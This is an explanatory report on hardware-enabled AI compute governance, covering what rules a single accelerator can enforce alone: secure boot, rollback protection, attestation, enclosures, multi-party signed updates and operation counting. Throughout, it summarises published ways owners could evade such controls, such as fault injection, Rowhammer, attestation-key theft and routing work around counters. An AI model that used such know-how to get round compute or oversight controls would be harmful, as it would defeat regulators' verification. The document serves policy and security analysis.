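# Which compute rules a single AI accelerator can enforce without outside information

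## What a chip can know by itself

An AI accelerator is a chip built for matrix arithmetic, which makes up nearly all the work of training or running a neural network. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An Nvidia H100, a common reference point, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format commonly used for training.

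Every accelerator runs firmware, the low-level code that starts and manages the hardware. An owner can swap ordinary software at will. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that firmware is harder to replace because a chip with secure boot runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature.

Developers train frontier models on clusters of thousands of chips, which divide the model and the data among themselves and exchange intermediate results over an interconnect. The interconnect includes very fast links inside a server or rack, such as Nvidia's NVLink, and slower network links beyond it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of the scale at the frontier. A model's training compute is the total number of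 operations that go into it, over all chips and all stages that count. Lawmakers use that total as a rough proxy for how capable a model may be, with thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in a US executive order since revoked.

### Why put the rule in the chip

Those thresholds depend on what developers choose to report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical means of checking a reported figure in the EU, the US or the UK. To verify one, a regulator has to examine logs, code or machines, all of which can reveal how a company builds its models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, count leaks of strategic and commercial information among the main risks of governing AI through compute. The problem is worse between rival states because, as Petrie and Aarne point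 out, there may be no inspector whom all sides would trust to examine their AI programmes closely.

A chip that applied the rule itself would get around this. If an accelerator halts after a set number of operations, nobody has to find out what the operations were for. The rule also travels with the hardware, which matters when the hardware is hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which a public search for large data centres had located the buildings housing about 15 per cent. (The search went only after large sites, so a determined government could presumably do better.)

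The proposals are recent and started from export controls. *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, introduced the phrase "on-chip governance mechanisms". It proposed that every high-performance data-centre AI chip have a hardened security module that would block the chip unless its firmware and, where required, its operating licence were up to date. The same year, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described two mechanisms that most later work builds on. One is a licence that lets a chip do a stated amount of work. The other is the fixed set, under which a chip exchanges data at high speed only with a predetermined group of chips.

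A more ambitious design, flexHEG (short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees"), followed in August 2024. It grew from a concept by David "davidad" Dalrymple, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part report on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a tamper-proof enclosure contains both the accelerator and a guarantee processor, a small trusted processor that sits between the accelerator and everything else and can apply rules to the accelerator. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), made the strongest form of the privacy case, that checks on the device would remove the need for central chip registries, geolocation and even human inspections.

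Proposals for international AI agreements have since included hardware controls. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include limits on bandwidth or latency between chips, four include kill-switches, three include licences delivered through firmware, and two cap the speed or numerical precision of the arithmetic.

### Built in, measured, told

Whether a chip can enforce a rule without outside reports depends on where its information comes from. That information falls into three classes.

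A chip leaves the factory with some facts built in. Each chip has a serial number or device ID, and an H100 also has cryptographic keys that Nvidia fuses into it at manufacture. A maker can add a regulator's public key, which lets the chip recognise that regulator's signature later, and can fix limits in the circuitry, such as a maximum rate or a list of partner chips. Nobody can alter such a limit, which prevents tampering but also rules out updates. Ansari puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at roughly six months. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that an older generation of accelerators stays useful at the frontier for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. At that rate, frontier training compute would grow by a factor of 40 to 220 over that period, while the built-in limit stayed the same.

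A chip can also measure its temperature and much of its own activity. O'Gara and colleagues reproduce RAND's list of quantities that a chip could meter: use of its floating-point and integer arithmetic units, data moved to and from memory, data moved over the interconnect and over PCIe (the standard connection to the host computer), energy, and clock cycles. Much of this needs no new circuitry, because the H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, link traffic, memory accesses and power. But these counters are debugging tools, and Ansari judges them the weakest basis for a rule that an owner wants to break. Power readings have one advantage over the others, which is that they are difficult to falsify without physically modifying the hardware, according to Petrie and Aarne.

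A chip can track elapsed time by counting its own clock cycles, but only while it has power. To keep the calendar date, it needs a clock with its own battery, set at the factory and protected against tampering. Otherwise, it has to get the date from an outside source.

The third class is everything the chip receives as a statement: licences, firmware updates, signed orders, satellite signals, claims by other chips, and the owner's description of the job. This is what "outside information" means here. A signed message is still outside information, because the signature establishes who wrote it but the chip has not measured its content.

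A chip can measure how much data arrives over a link but may be unable to verify the information in it. For example, it can count 400 gigabytes arriving in an hour. If that data includes a message that the sender is one of only eight chips working on the job, the receiving chip has no way to check that number by itself.

A local rule is one that a chip can apply using only what its maker built in and what it measures. Several designs that their proponents call local are not local in this sense. The flexHEG memo lists inputs its compliance processor might need, including the instructions going into the accelerator, performance counters, a protected clock, authenticated inputs from other compliance processors and, optionally, a proof of location. The first three are measurements, but the last two arrive as messages, even if the check itself then runs privately.

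### The owner controls the inputs

The strictness matters because messages to the chip are less reliable than its own measurements. Whoever has the chip also controls the cables, the network, the power supply and the building, so they can discard, delay or replay any message sent to it. But if the chip holds a regulator's public key and the regulator keeps the matching private key secret, the owner cannot forge a message that the chip will accept as the regulator's.

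So an owner can block messages but not forge them, which makes an order to stop much weaker than a permission to run. If a regulator sends a signed order to halt a group of chips, the owner can disconnect the management network and the chips will keep working, because a chip can't distinguish a blocked order from one that was never sent. If the chips instead need a signed permission to continue, blocking that message stops them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) bases its offline licences on this principle. A chip without a valid licence does no computation, and a regulator revokes the right to use it by not issuing the next licence.

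A message constrains an unwilling owner only if the chip is more restricted without it than with it. O'Gara and colleagues, who do not apply this test, describe an adjustable cap on the number of chips that may connect to one another. Each chip checks the cap periodically and cuts its connections when a regulator lowers it. An unwilling owner has reason to let through a message that raises the cap and block one that lowers it, so the scheme works only if the old cap expires by itself and leaves the chip with a tighter limit. Petrie and colleagues handle rule changes in flexHEG this way. The guarantee processor could block the accelerator unless it receives a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, so the owner needs the update even though it may contain an unwelcome rule.

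The chip must also reject old permissions that someone replays, since their signatures are still valid. It can either record which permissions it has used or issue a fresh random number that the next permission must include. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) uses the random number and estimates that this requires about 10 kilobytes of data to leave the chip. That may worry operators who cut a data centre off from outside networks so that no data leaves it.

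Relying on permissions may be the right choice for many purposes, but it has two drawbacks that a rule using only built-in facts and measurements avoids. First, whoever grants a permission can ask questions before doing so. In Petrie's scheme, the licence application could require the owner's identity, the purpose of the work and the location of the chips, which is much of what enforcement inside the chip was supposed to keep private. Second, the scheme gives the licensor the power to switch off another party's computers, which Ansari expects many states to find unacceptable.

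A chip's own measurements are reliable only if the chip is intact, because an owner who can load altered firmware or rewire a counter controls those measurements as well as the chip's messages.

### The formula for training compute

Suppose the chip is intact. How much of a training-compute threshold could it apply from the inside? The standard estimate from hardware is

C = n × r × u × t

where C is training compute in FLOP, n the number of chips, r the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s, u the utilisation (the fraction of the peak that the chips achieve on average) and t the duration of the run in seconds. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give it in this form, and the European Commission (2025) lists a hardware-based approach first among the ways of estimating training compute in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models.

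The peak rate r is built into the chip, with a different value for each number format. Utilisation u is measured as the number of operations a chip performed divided by the number it could have performed at its peak rate in the same time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts the typical value for large distributed runs at 30 to 50 per cent, with the rest lost to waits for memory and the network. A chip with a reliable operation counter doesn't need the separate factors, because r × u × t for one chip is the number on the counter.

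The t in that product is the chip's own powered time, which may differ from the length of the run. Chips in large clusters fail and operators replace them, so a given chip may join a run halfway through, or spend part of the month on someone else's job. Written without the simplifying assumption that all chips behave alike, the formula is a sum,

C = r₁u₁t₁ + r₂u₂t₂ + … + rₙuₙtₙ

and each chip can supply one term of it, provided that it counts only the work belonging to the run.

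A chip cannot determine by itself n, the number of chips in the run. Suppose each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and runs at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days. It performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. With 1,000 such chips, the run totals 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under both legal thresholds. With 10,000, it totals 3.5 × 10^25 and passes the European threshold of 10^25. With 30,000, it just passes the other threshold, 10^26. The operation counter on each chip shows the same number in all three cases.

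A chip cannot tell by itself how much hardware a training run uses. Epoch AI estimates that hardware quantity accounted for a median of about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute among the top ten models, and 48 per cent among the top five. The number of chips isn't readily available from the cluster either. O'Gara and colleagues note that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, and that a server's host processor may lack information about the cluster's overall layout.

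A second standard method starts from the model instead of the hardware. It multiplies the operations in one forward pass through the network by three, to allow for the backward pass used to adjust the weights, then by the number of training examples and the number of times the run goes through them. This avoids n but requires the sizes of the whole model and dataset. In a large run, one chip typically holds only a slice of the model and handles only a share of the examples, if it receives any raw examples at all.

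The rules that policymakers might want from a chip differ a good deal in how much they ask for beyond its own counters:

| Candidate rule | Built-in facts it needs | Measurements it needs | Outside information it may need | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved firmware only | Manufacturer's public key, lowest permitted version | Check of the code at start-up | News that an approved version has a flaw | Can a chip reject firmware that was sound when its maker signed it? |
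| Operation cap | The limit | Running count of operations that survives a loss of power | A licence, if the cap is to be renewable | What does a cap on one chip do to a run that can add more chips? |
| Rate cap | The limit in FLOP/s | Operations per second | None | Would slower chips prevent a large run or only make it longer and dearer? |
| Cluster-size limit | Permitted partners or permitted link speed | Traffic on the chip's own links | Identities of other chips, and the value of n | Can link traffic stand in for a count of chips? |
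| Distributed total | The threshold | The chip's own operations | Every other chip's count, and which model each count belongs to | Who adds up the counts, and what stops an owner from leaving some out? |
| Purpose | A definition of the forbidden workload | Instructions, memory and link patterns, power | The owner's account of the job | Do permitted and forbidden jobs differ in their arithmetic? |
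| Location | Permitted region | Delay between a message and its reply | Replies from a landmark (a trusted server at a known place) or satellite signals | Does anything inside a chip depend on where it is? |

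## Secure boot and the integrity of the rule

Most of these rules would be small pieces of firmware on the chip. An operation cap, for example, needs code that reads the operation counter and stops the arithmetic units once the count exceeds the limit. Anyone who can replace that code can remove the check, and the chip will then run without a cap even though its counter still works. Every other firmware rule therefore depends on the first rule in the table, that the chip runs only approved firmware.

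### How a chip checks its firmware

Many chips already enforce this rule through secure boot. Nvidia's documentation for its BlueField network processors defines it as a process that verifies each element of the start-up before that element runs, and that halts or enters a special state if a check fails. In outline:

1. When the power comes on, the chip runs a short program from read-only memory that the factory fixed in the silicon. Nothing checks this program and all the later checks rest on it, so engineers call it the root of trust.
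2. The program fetches the next piece of firmware and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit.
3. It uses the manufacturer's public key to check that the manufacturer signed that hash. The chip must have the key built in, or at least a fingerprint of it. Otherwise an attacker could supply a home-made signature along with a matching key.
4. It compares the firmware's version number with the lowest version the chip still permits, and rejects anything older.
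5. If every check passes, the new firmware takes over and checks the next piece in the same way.

On Nvidia's H100 and its Blackwell successors, a small dedicated processor starts this chain. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, describes how this processor boots from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the host computer. The driver on the host then sends it the location of the next firmware, a 384-bit hash, a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which authenticates and launches the larger program that manages the GPU.

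So the host delivers the firmware but does not decide whether it passes. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the H100's start-up by intercepting traffic between the GPU and its drivers, and found that these firmware files usually come bundled with ordinary driver releases. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the hardware also prevents any change to the firmware between loading and the next reset. Nvidia's DGX B200 server blocks unsigned firmware images earlier, before they are stored, using a feature that the *Security* page of its guide calls Secure Flash.

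The version check matters because old firmware keeps its valid signature. Suppose version 5 has a flaw that lets users skip the operation cap, and version 6 fixes it. Without rollback protection, an owner could reinstall version 5. To prevent this, the chip has to store the lowest version it permits somewhere the owner cannot reset. One common place is a row of fuses, which the chip can burn but never restore.

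Nvidia's *Bootloader Ratcheting* documents this method for its automotive chips. Before burning a fuse, the start-up code checks that the supply voltages and the chip's temperature are suitable. If they aren't, it continues booting and tries again next time. That is sensible in a car, whose owner has no reason to interfere. A chip meant to restrain its owner, who controls the power and cooling, would have to burn the fuse before it could run.

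For data-centre GPUs, Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that systems with version 1.8.0 or later of the firmware for its multi-GPU Hopper boards do not support a return to 1.7.1 or earlier. ("Not supported" could mean that the hardware blocks the older version, or only that Nvidia won't help anyone who installs it.)

Whatever storage method it uses, rollback protection takes effect only once the newer version is on the chip. A chip that has never received version 6 has no record that version 6 exists and will go on accepting version 5.

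### Attestation is for someone else

Secure boot and remote attestation do different jobs. On the H100, secure boot ensures that only verified firmware can start the GPU, while remote attestation gives outside systems cryptographic proof of the GPU's state (*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, 2025).

To attest, the chip hashes the firmware it has loaded and signs the result. Gu and colleagues traced how an H100 does this. The GPU derives a signing key from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware. Its attestation report contains 64 measurement records. A verifier, a program outside the GPU, compares them with reference values that it downloads from Nvidia and checks with another Nvidia service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.

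A local rule does not need attestation, because firmware that stops the chip at a limit does so whether or not anyone receives a report. Attestation alone does not restrain an owner, who can decline to produce a report and keep computing. It becomes useful when others have to rely on the chip, such as an auditor or another chip that receives its operation count.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. By attaching equipment costing under $1,000 to a server's memory connection, they recovered the keys that Intel server processors use to sign attestation reports. They could then run GPU jobs outside the protected environment while still passing Nvidia's attestation. On AMD servers, the attack compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data in use. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*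 (2025) announced that AMD planned no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for the product, and Intel (2025) took the same position. Forged reports could deceive a regulator who relied on them, but the stolen keys would not let an attacker change a rule in the GPU's own firmware, because they belong to the host's processor and cannot sign GPU firmware.

### What a valid signature leaves open

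A signature on firmware shows who approved the code but doesn't show that it is free of mistakes, and manufacturers often sign flawed code without knowing it. Vulners' *CVE-2025-33199*, for instance, records a flaw in the firmware of Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, that could lead to incorrect control flow and data tampering. Secure boot does not protect against such flaws, because it loads approved code whether or not it contains them.

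The check may also be faulty. Researchers at Google found a weakness, known as EntrySign, in how AMD processors validate signatures on microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a CPU. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected. An attacker needs administrator rights on the machine, according to TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*. Those rights are hard for an outsider to get, but the machine's owner already has them. Although the flaw is in CPUs rather than accelerators, it lasted through five generations of a mass-market product from an experienced designer, which suggests that nobody should assume a new chip's signature check is sound just because the specification calls for one.

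Leaving out the check is worse. *FAARM* (2025) proposes firmware authentication for Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. It responds to an attack called MOLE, which worked because the GPU's controller loaded its firmware from an untrusted source. By altering the firmware, attackers could copy data from protected memory and falsify the results of computations. An owner with the same control could also falsify an operation count.

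Other attacks begin after a clean start-up. *GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer, in which repeatedly accessing some memory cells flips bits in neighbouring ones, to gain elevated privileges on an Nvidia GPU and then on its host computer. The researchers could write to the memory of both, tamper with AI models and steal cryptographic keys. They also found a flaw in Nvidia's driver. They showed the complete attack on only one GPU, and tested other models and driver versions with simulated bit flips. The attack required no forged firmware, so a local rule's running total and settings, as well as the code that uses them, need protection for as long as the chip operates.

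On an H100, that protection depends on whether Nvidia's confidential-computing mode is on. The mode is meant to protect a cloud customer's data from the operator of the machine. Gu and colleagues explain that when it is off, an administrator can freely read and change the GPU's control registers and memory. When it is on, a hardware firewall hides nearly all of them. The researchers scanned the register space with the mode on, and 99.78 per cent of reads returned zero. The scan still returned values for 1,042 fields, and Nvidia has not published what most of them do. A rule that kept its state in registers or ordinary GPU memory would need the firewall permanently on, but today the user chooses the mode.

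Gu and colleagues also found that the mode encrypts the contents of commands from the host's driver to the GPU's management processor but leaves most of the accompanying metadata in the clear. A hostile host could reorder, repeat or omit commands. A rule would be safer if it used measurements taken directly from the arithmetic units instead of relying on the driver to signal that a job had begun.

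Most of the firmware is closed, so outsiders have to infer how it behaves. Nvidia can presumably inspect its own code more thoroughly, but that helps only those who trust Nvidia, and the governments most interested in a local rule are those that don't trust one another's companies.

### When the owner has the chip on a bench

The security model of Nvidia's confidential mode covers an attacker who removes a GPU from its slot or tries to load altered firmware. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks such as opening the package to probe the circuits, which Gu and colleagues describe as difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Someone renting computing time from a cloud company can reasonably accept that exclusion, but a regulator can't if it wants to enforce a rule on a government with its own laboratories. CNAS warned in 2024 that commercial versions of these features are not generally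 designed to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

The best-known physical threat to secure boot is fault injection. Petrie and Aarne explain that disturbing the supply voltage during the signature check can make an unprotected chip accept unsigned firmware. Lasers can cause similar errors. Designers respond by having the chip repeat important steps and compare the results, and by adding circuits that detect the disturbance.

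*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes to remove the single point of failure by replacing the one check at start-up with thousands of small security blocks on the chip. Each block would control a minor but necessary operation, such as routing data left or right. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the working circuits packed around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. In the paper, the blocks check licences, but the same redundancy could protect a built-in limit.

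The level of security a chip needs depends on how many chips an attacker must alter. To evade a limit on large training runs, an owner would need to alter thousands, so a working method may still be too expensive if each chip takes days of skilled labour and some are destroyed in the process. A software flaw avoids this expense per chip because, once someone finds it, it can be exploited on every chip with the same firmware.

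#### Enclosures

A second line of defence is a physical enclosure around the accelerator. The simpler kind is tamper-evident, which means it shows if someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that data centres could adapt the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material, although attackers have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals. Someone must still inspect the seal and act if it is broken, so tamper evidence suits agreements with inspections but adds little to a rule that a chip must enforce alone.

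That rule needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which detects a breach and acts on it. A typical design runs a fine conductive mesh through the walls and monitors its resistance or capacitance, which changes if anything cuts the mesh. Other sensors can watch for light, radiation, odd voltages or sudden temperature changes. The sensors need a battery, because an owner could otherwise cut the power before opening the enclosure.

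Erasing the secret keys is an adequate response if the aim is to protect data. But an owner who only wants an accelerator without a rule may not miss them, so the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to do it:

- Charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage through critical components. A third party could add these to existing designs.
- The maker could scatter antifuses through the chip, which are connections that start open and close for good when a high voltage passes through them. Closing the wrong ones would make the chip useless. This has to be part of the design from the start.
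- A thin layer of reactive material on the chip could burn out essential parts. They call this option more experimental.

All three introduce a new risk for honest owners, because a false alarm destroys an expensive machine.

An alternative without a battery derives a key from the enclosure. Every enclosure has slight physical irregularities, and a circuit called a physically unclonable function (PUF) can turn measurements of them into a key. If somebody drills through the wall, the measurements change and the key is lost. To make this stop the accelerator as well, the maker would use the key to encrypt something the accelerator needs to run, such as its firmware. But the firmware is likely to be the same on many chips, so one employee who leaked an unencrypted copy could undo the protection on all of them. Generating the key may also take seconds, which is too slow to catch some attacks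 without active sensors as a backup.

Few products have reached the top grade for this kind of protection, which is level 4 of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. NIST's *Certificate #4558* and sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* list two of IBM's cards at level 4 under FIPS 140-2, the older version of the standard, both with a sunset date of 21 September 2026.

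These cards handle keys and signatures, so they are a poor guide to protecting an accelerator. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the wall that keeps attackers out would have to let that heat out through holes for air or pipes for liquid. A larger enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to build and cool, but technicians could not open it to replace failed accelerators, so the maker would have to include spares. An attacker who broke in would also get many chips at once. Petrie and Aarne, who favour the approach, think that nation-states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available and that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

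#### Before the chip reaches its owner

An attacker with influence over a factory may be able to tamper with chips during manufacture instead of breaking into them later. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check chips from design to fabrication and concludes that no single technique gives sufficient protection.

Random inspection helps, and its effect is easy to calculate. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the last part of the flexHEG report, suggest dismantling and imaging perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If inspectors pick each device with probability p, the chance that they pick at least one of n altered devices is

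1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, the chance of detecting at least one altered device is under 10 per cent if there are 100 of them, 63 per cent if there are 1,000, and more than 99 per cent if there are 5,000. This assumes that inspectors recognise every altered device they examine. Sampling is therefore a good safeguard against cheating on the scale of a frontier training run, but a poor one against a few altered chips.

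### Where to put the trusted processor

An enclosure protects whatever is inside it, but something inside must still apply the rule. The flexHEG designs give this task to the guarantee processor, partly because a small, simple processor is much easier to audit than a whole accelerator, and its designers could publish the plans without giving away the accelerator's trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne compare several places for it:

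| Place | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| A management processor already on the accelerator | Direct access to the chip's state, and wiring that is hard to reach; new firmware might be enough | The design is proprietary, so outsiders would struggle to audit it |
| High-bandwidth memory, the stacks beside the accelerator that hold its working data | Could read the model's weights and recheck a sample of calculations | Current stacks have little or no programmable logic |
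| Network interface controller, which connects the accelerator to the wider network | Third parties can already make and replace it | Must keep pace with links of up to 800 gigabits per second; large operators have their own systems |
| Server management module | Easy to swap, and already has readings of the board's power use | Lies off the main data path, so an owner can more easily supply false readings |
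| A new dedicated block or separate small chip | Designers could plan it for security and audit from the start | Takes years, and a block inside the accelerator does nothing for chips already sold |

The accelerator's management processor is the natural place to enforce a purely local rule, such as an operation cap, because its measurements need not cross any wire that an owner can reach. Nvidia GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores of this sort. The network controller suits an interlock, which matters more for rules about links between chips.

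A government may refuse a guarantee processor designed by a rival because it might contain a back door. One solution is to install processors from different makers and have them vote. With three, two sound ones could overrule a compromised one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if there are only two blocs, each could supply a processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. They suppose that this kind of duplication might raise the overhead from 5 to 10 per cent of the hardware's cost, which they don't consider prohibitive. With the two-processor design, however, either bloc could lock the other's chips by making its own processor give a different output.

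New hardware also takes years to have an effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding security features to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. They add the 2.7 to 3.9 years that older chips remain useful at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts serious work. If that work started at the end of 2026, the period would end between 2030 and 2034.

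The second part of that estimate relies on Epoch AI's finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was doubling every ten months. At that pace, the total grows roughly 9- to 26-fold in 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the share provided by chips in service at the start falls to between 4 and 11 per cent. Those chips would still work, and they would keep a larger share for longer if growth slowed. Retrofitted parts or new firmware could arrive sooner, in two to four years if they prove easy to integrate, but they would rely on the existing chips' physical security.

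### The update dilemma

A chip that accepts no messages after manufacture can never have its bugs fixed or its limits changed, even though some of the assumptions behind its firmware will stop holding during its years of service. If someone finds a way around its operation cap in the first month, the cap can be bypassed on every chip of that model from then on.

A chip that accepts signed updates can be repaired, but its rule is only as dependable as whoever holds the signing key. The key holder, or a thief who copied the key, could remove the limit for a favoured company, tighten it to hurt a competitor, or add code that spies on the chip's owner. The rule is also not strictly local, because every update is outside information.

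#### Several signatures instead of one

The usual proposal is to divide the power to sign updates among several parties. In a k-of-n scheme, the chip holds the public keys of n parties and installs an update only if at least k of them have signed it. Petrie and Aarne give the procedure in a few lines of code. The chip hashes the new firmware, takes each signature in turn, ignores any from a party that is unknown or already counted, checks the rest against the stored keys, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures. This procedure needs only the update and what the maker built into the chip.

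When an update needs signatures from k of n parties, raising k makes a bad update harder to pass but a good one easier to block. Passing a bad update requires k parties to collude or a thief to steal k keys, while n − k + 1 parties can block a good one by refusing to sign. If five of seven signatures are required, five parties must collude to pass a bad update, and three can block a good one. If all seven are required, a single party can block any update, including an urgent security repair.

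Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto, because a voting majority could otherwise approve a rule that slows the kind of chip one country mainly uses. Their basic design therefore requires all of a small set of major states or blocs to sign. As a result, new restrictions arrive slowly, and only when the party least worried about the risk agrees to them. Varying the threshold would partly address this, by requiring fewer signatures to adjust a number slightly within a fixed range than to replace the whole firmware.

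#### Rules that expire

Signatures only keep bad updates out, so an owner can still refuse to install a good one. This makes the gap in rollback protection serious, because an owner who dislikes version 6 can stay on version 5 indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie point to a variant in which one state quietly delays an update until its rivals have installed theirs, leaving it the only one that can still do what the new rule forbids.

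The compulsory updates in the flexHEG designs limit such delays, because each set of rules expires and the chip then locks. The first versions might last only a month, while bugs are still turning up, and later versions might last longer. In a variant that Petrie and Aarne describe, periodic licences serve the same purpose, and each licence sets the lowest firmware version that may run. In both designs, owners can carry the files in by hand, so the chips need no internet connection.

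Expiry has several drawbacks. A known flaw can be exploited until the current period ends, which argues for short periods, but each renewal is work for the operator. The chip also needs a trustworthy clock, because if it counts its own cycles instead, an owner can leave chips switched off and save their permitted time for later. Finally, the chip depends on a regular supply of permissions, so it is no longer enforcing a local rule.

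The largest drawback is political, because every chip under the scheme stops if the signers cannot agree on the next version. A signer who has secretly freed its own chips could deliberately cause this. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the current version's life without agreeing on a new one. But some signers could then approve a stricter version in public and secretly sign an extension of the old one for their own data centres. The chips that received the extension would have no indication that a newer version existed. Attestation could expose some of this cheating, though not on chips whose owner claimed to have lost them in transit.

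#### A layer that nobody can change

The opposite approach is to make part of the firmware impossible for anyone to change. Aarne and Petrie discuss a baseline set of rules that the chip would return to, instead of locking, when its current version expires. The baseline would always permit computation on a small enough scale, so no signer could turn an owner's chips off completely. They compare it to a bill of rights. The baseline would also lower the stakes of failed negotiations, since a state that rejected the new rules would lose frontier training but keep most of its ordinary computing.

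However, a permanent layer brings back the original problem. If it contains a flaw, nobody can repair it without the owner's cooperation, and an owner who benefits from the flaw has no reason to cooperate. Its limit is also hard to choose, because a loose limit allows owners to let their rules expire and train large models under the baseline, while a strict one leaves the signers with nearly the same power as before. Aarne and Petrie think early versions of the technology could not include a permanent layer, because it would be technically very challenging.

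They also describe a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. It needs almost no mechanism, because an owner who is never forced to update will install only the updates that allow more. A manufacturer could start with a strict limit, such as a ban on all jobs above a moderate number of operations, and sign exceptions as particular uses proved safe. This suits a chip that must work without outside help, because it stays at its strictest setting if it receives no messages. But flaws in the first version remain, as with the baseline, and the limit cannot be lowered if better algorithms later make smaller training runs dangerous.

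## Counting and capping operations on one chip

Approved firmware can enforce a cap on operations only if it has a reliable count and a way to act on it. Accelerators do not need a lifetime count of operations for ordinary work, so a designer has to decide what to measure and how to convert it into operations.

### Ways to count

The most direct way to count a chip's operations is to measure the activity of its arithmetic units. On an Nvidia GPU, most AI work runs on tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) calculated utilisation from the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are busy and the clock frequency, both of which Nvidia's chips already report. The same readings also give a count of operations. An H100's tensor cores can perform 540,672 operations per cycle in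 a 16-bit format, at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. If they are busy for 40 per cent of the cycles in one second at that speed, they perform about 4 × 10^14 operations.

The researchers, who work at Nvidia, tested the method on 500 matrix multiplications of random sizes in each of seven combinations of chip and number format. The average error was between 0.6 and 3.5 percentage points of utilisation. After they corrected for padding (extra zeros that the chip multiplies to fill out a block), nearly all the estimates were within two points. For a chip at 40 per cent utilisation, an error of two points would change the count by 5 per cent.

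That is accurate enough for a cap, but the busy-cycle counter does not record the number format, and an H100 performs four times as many operations per cycle in an 8-bit format as in the more precise TF32. The counter also omits the chip's general-purpose cores. This hardly matters in a typical transformer layer, where matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8 per cent of the operations. But an owner could evade the counter by running the multiplications on those cores at roughly a fifteenth of the speed, so a cap would have to count operations there too.

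The counter is also open to tampering. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that no tamper-resistant way to read such counters exists yet.

A chip can also calculate the number of operations from the programs it receives. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MNK operations, because each of the MN results needs K multiplications and about K additions. Profiling tools apply similar rules to other instructions. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of AI workloads on small devices, counts an addition or multiplication as one operation and a fused multiply-add, which does both in one step, as two.

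This count is exact for a known operation, but Petrie and Aarne point out that no method can predict the behaviour of every program, or even whether it will finish. In some AI models, the parts of the network used also depend on the input data, so nobody can know the total number of operations in advance. A chip can avoid both problems by logging operations as they run, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would generate about 10 kilobytes of records per second on each accelerator.

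An owner might falsify this count by giving the chip a false description of a program. To detect this, the guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. Developers could also be limited to a library of operations that the processor can check, though they would have to adapt their software to the library.

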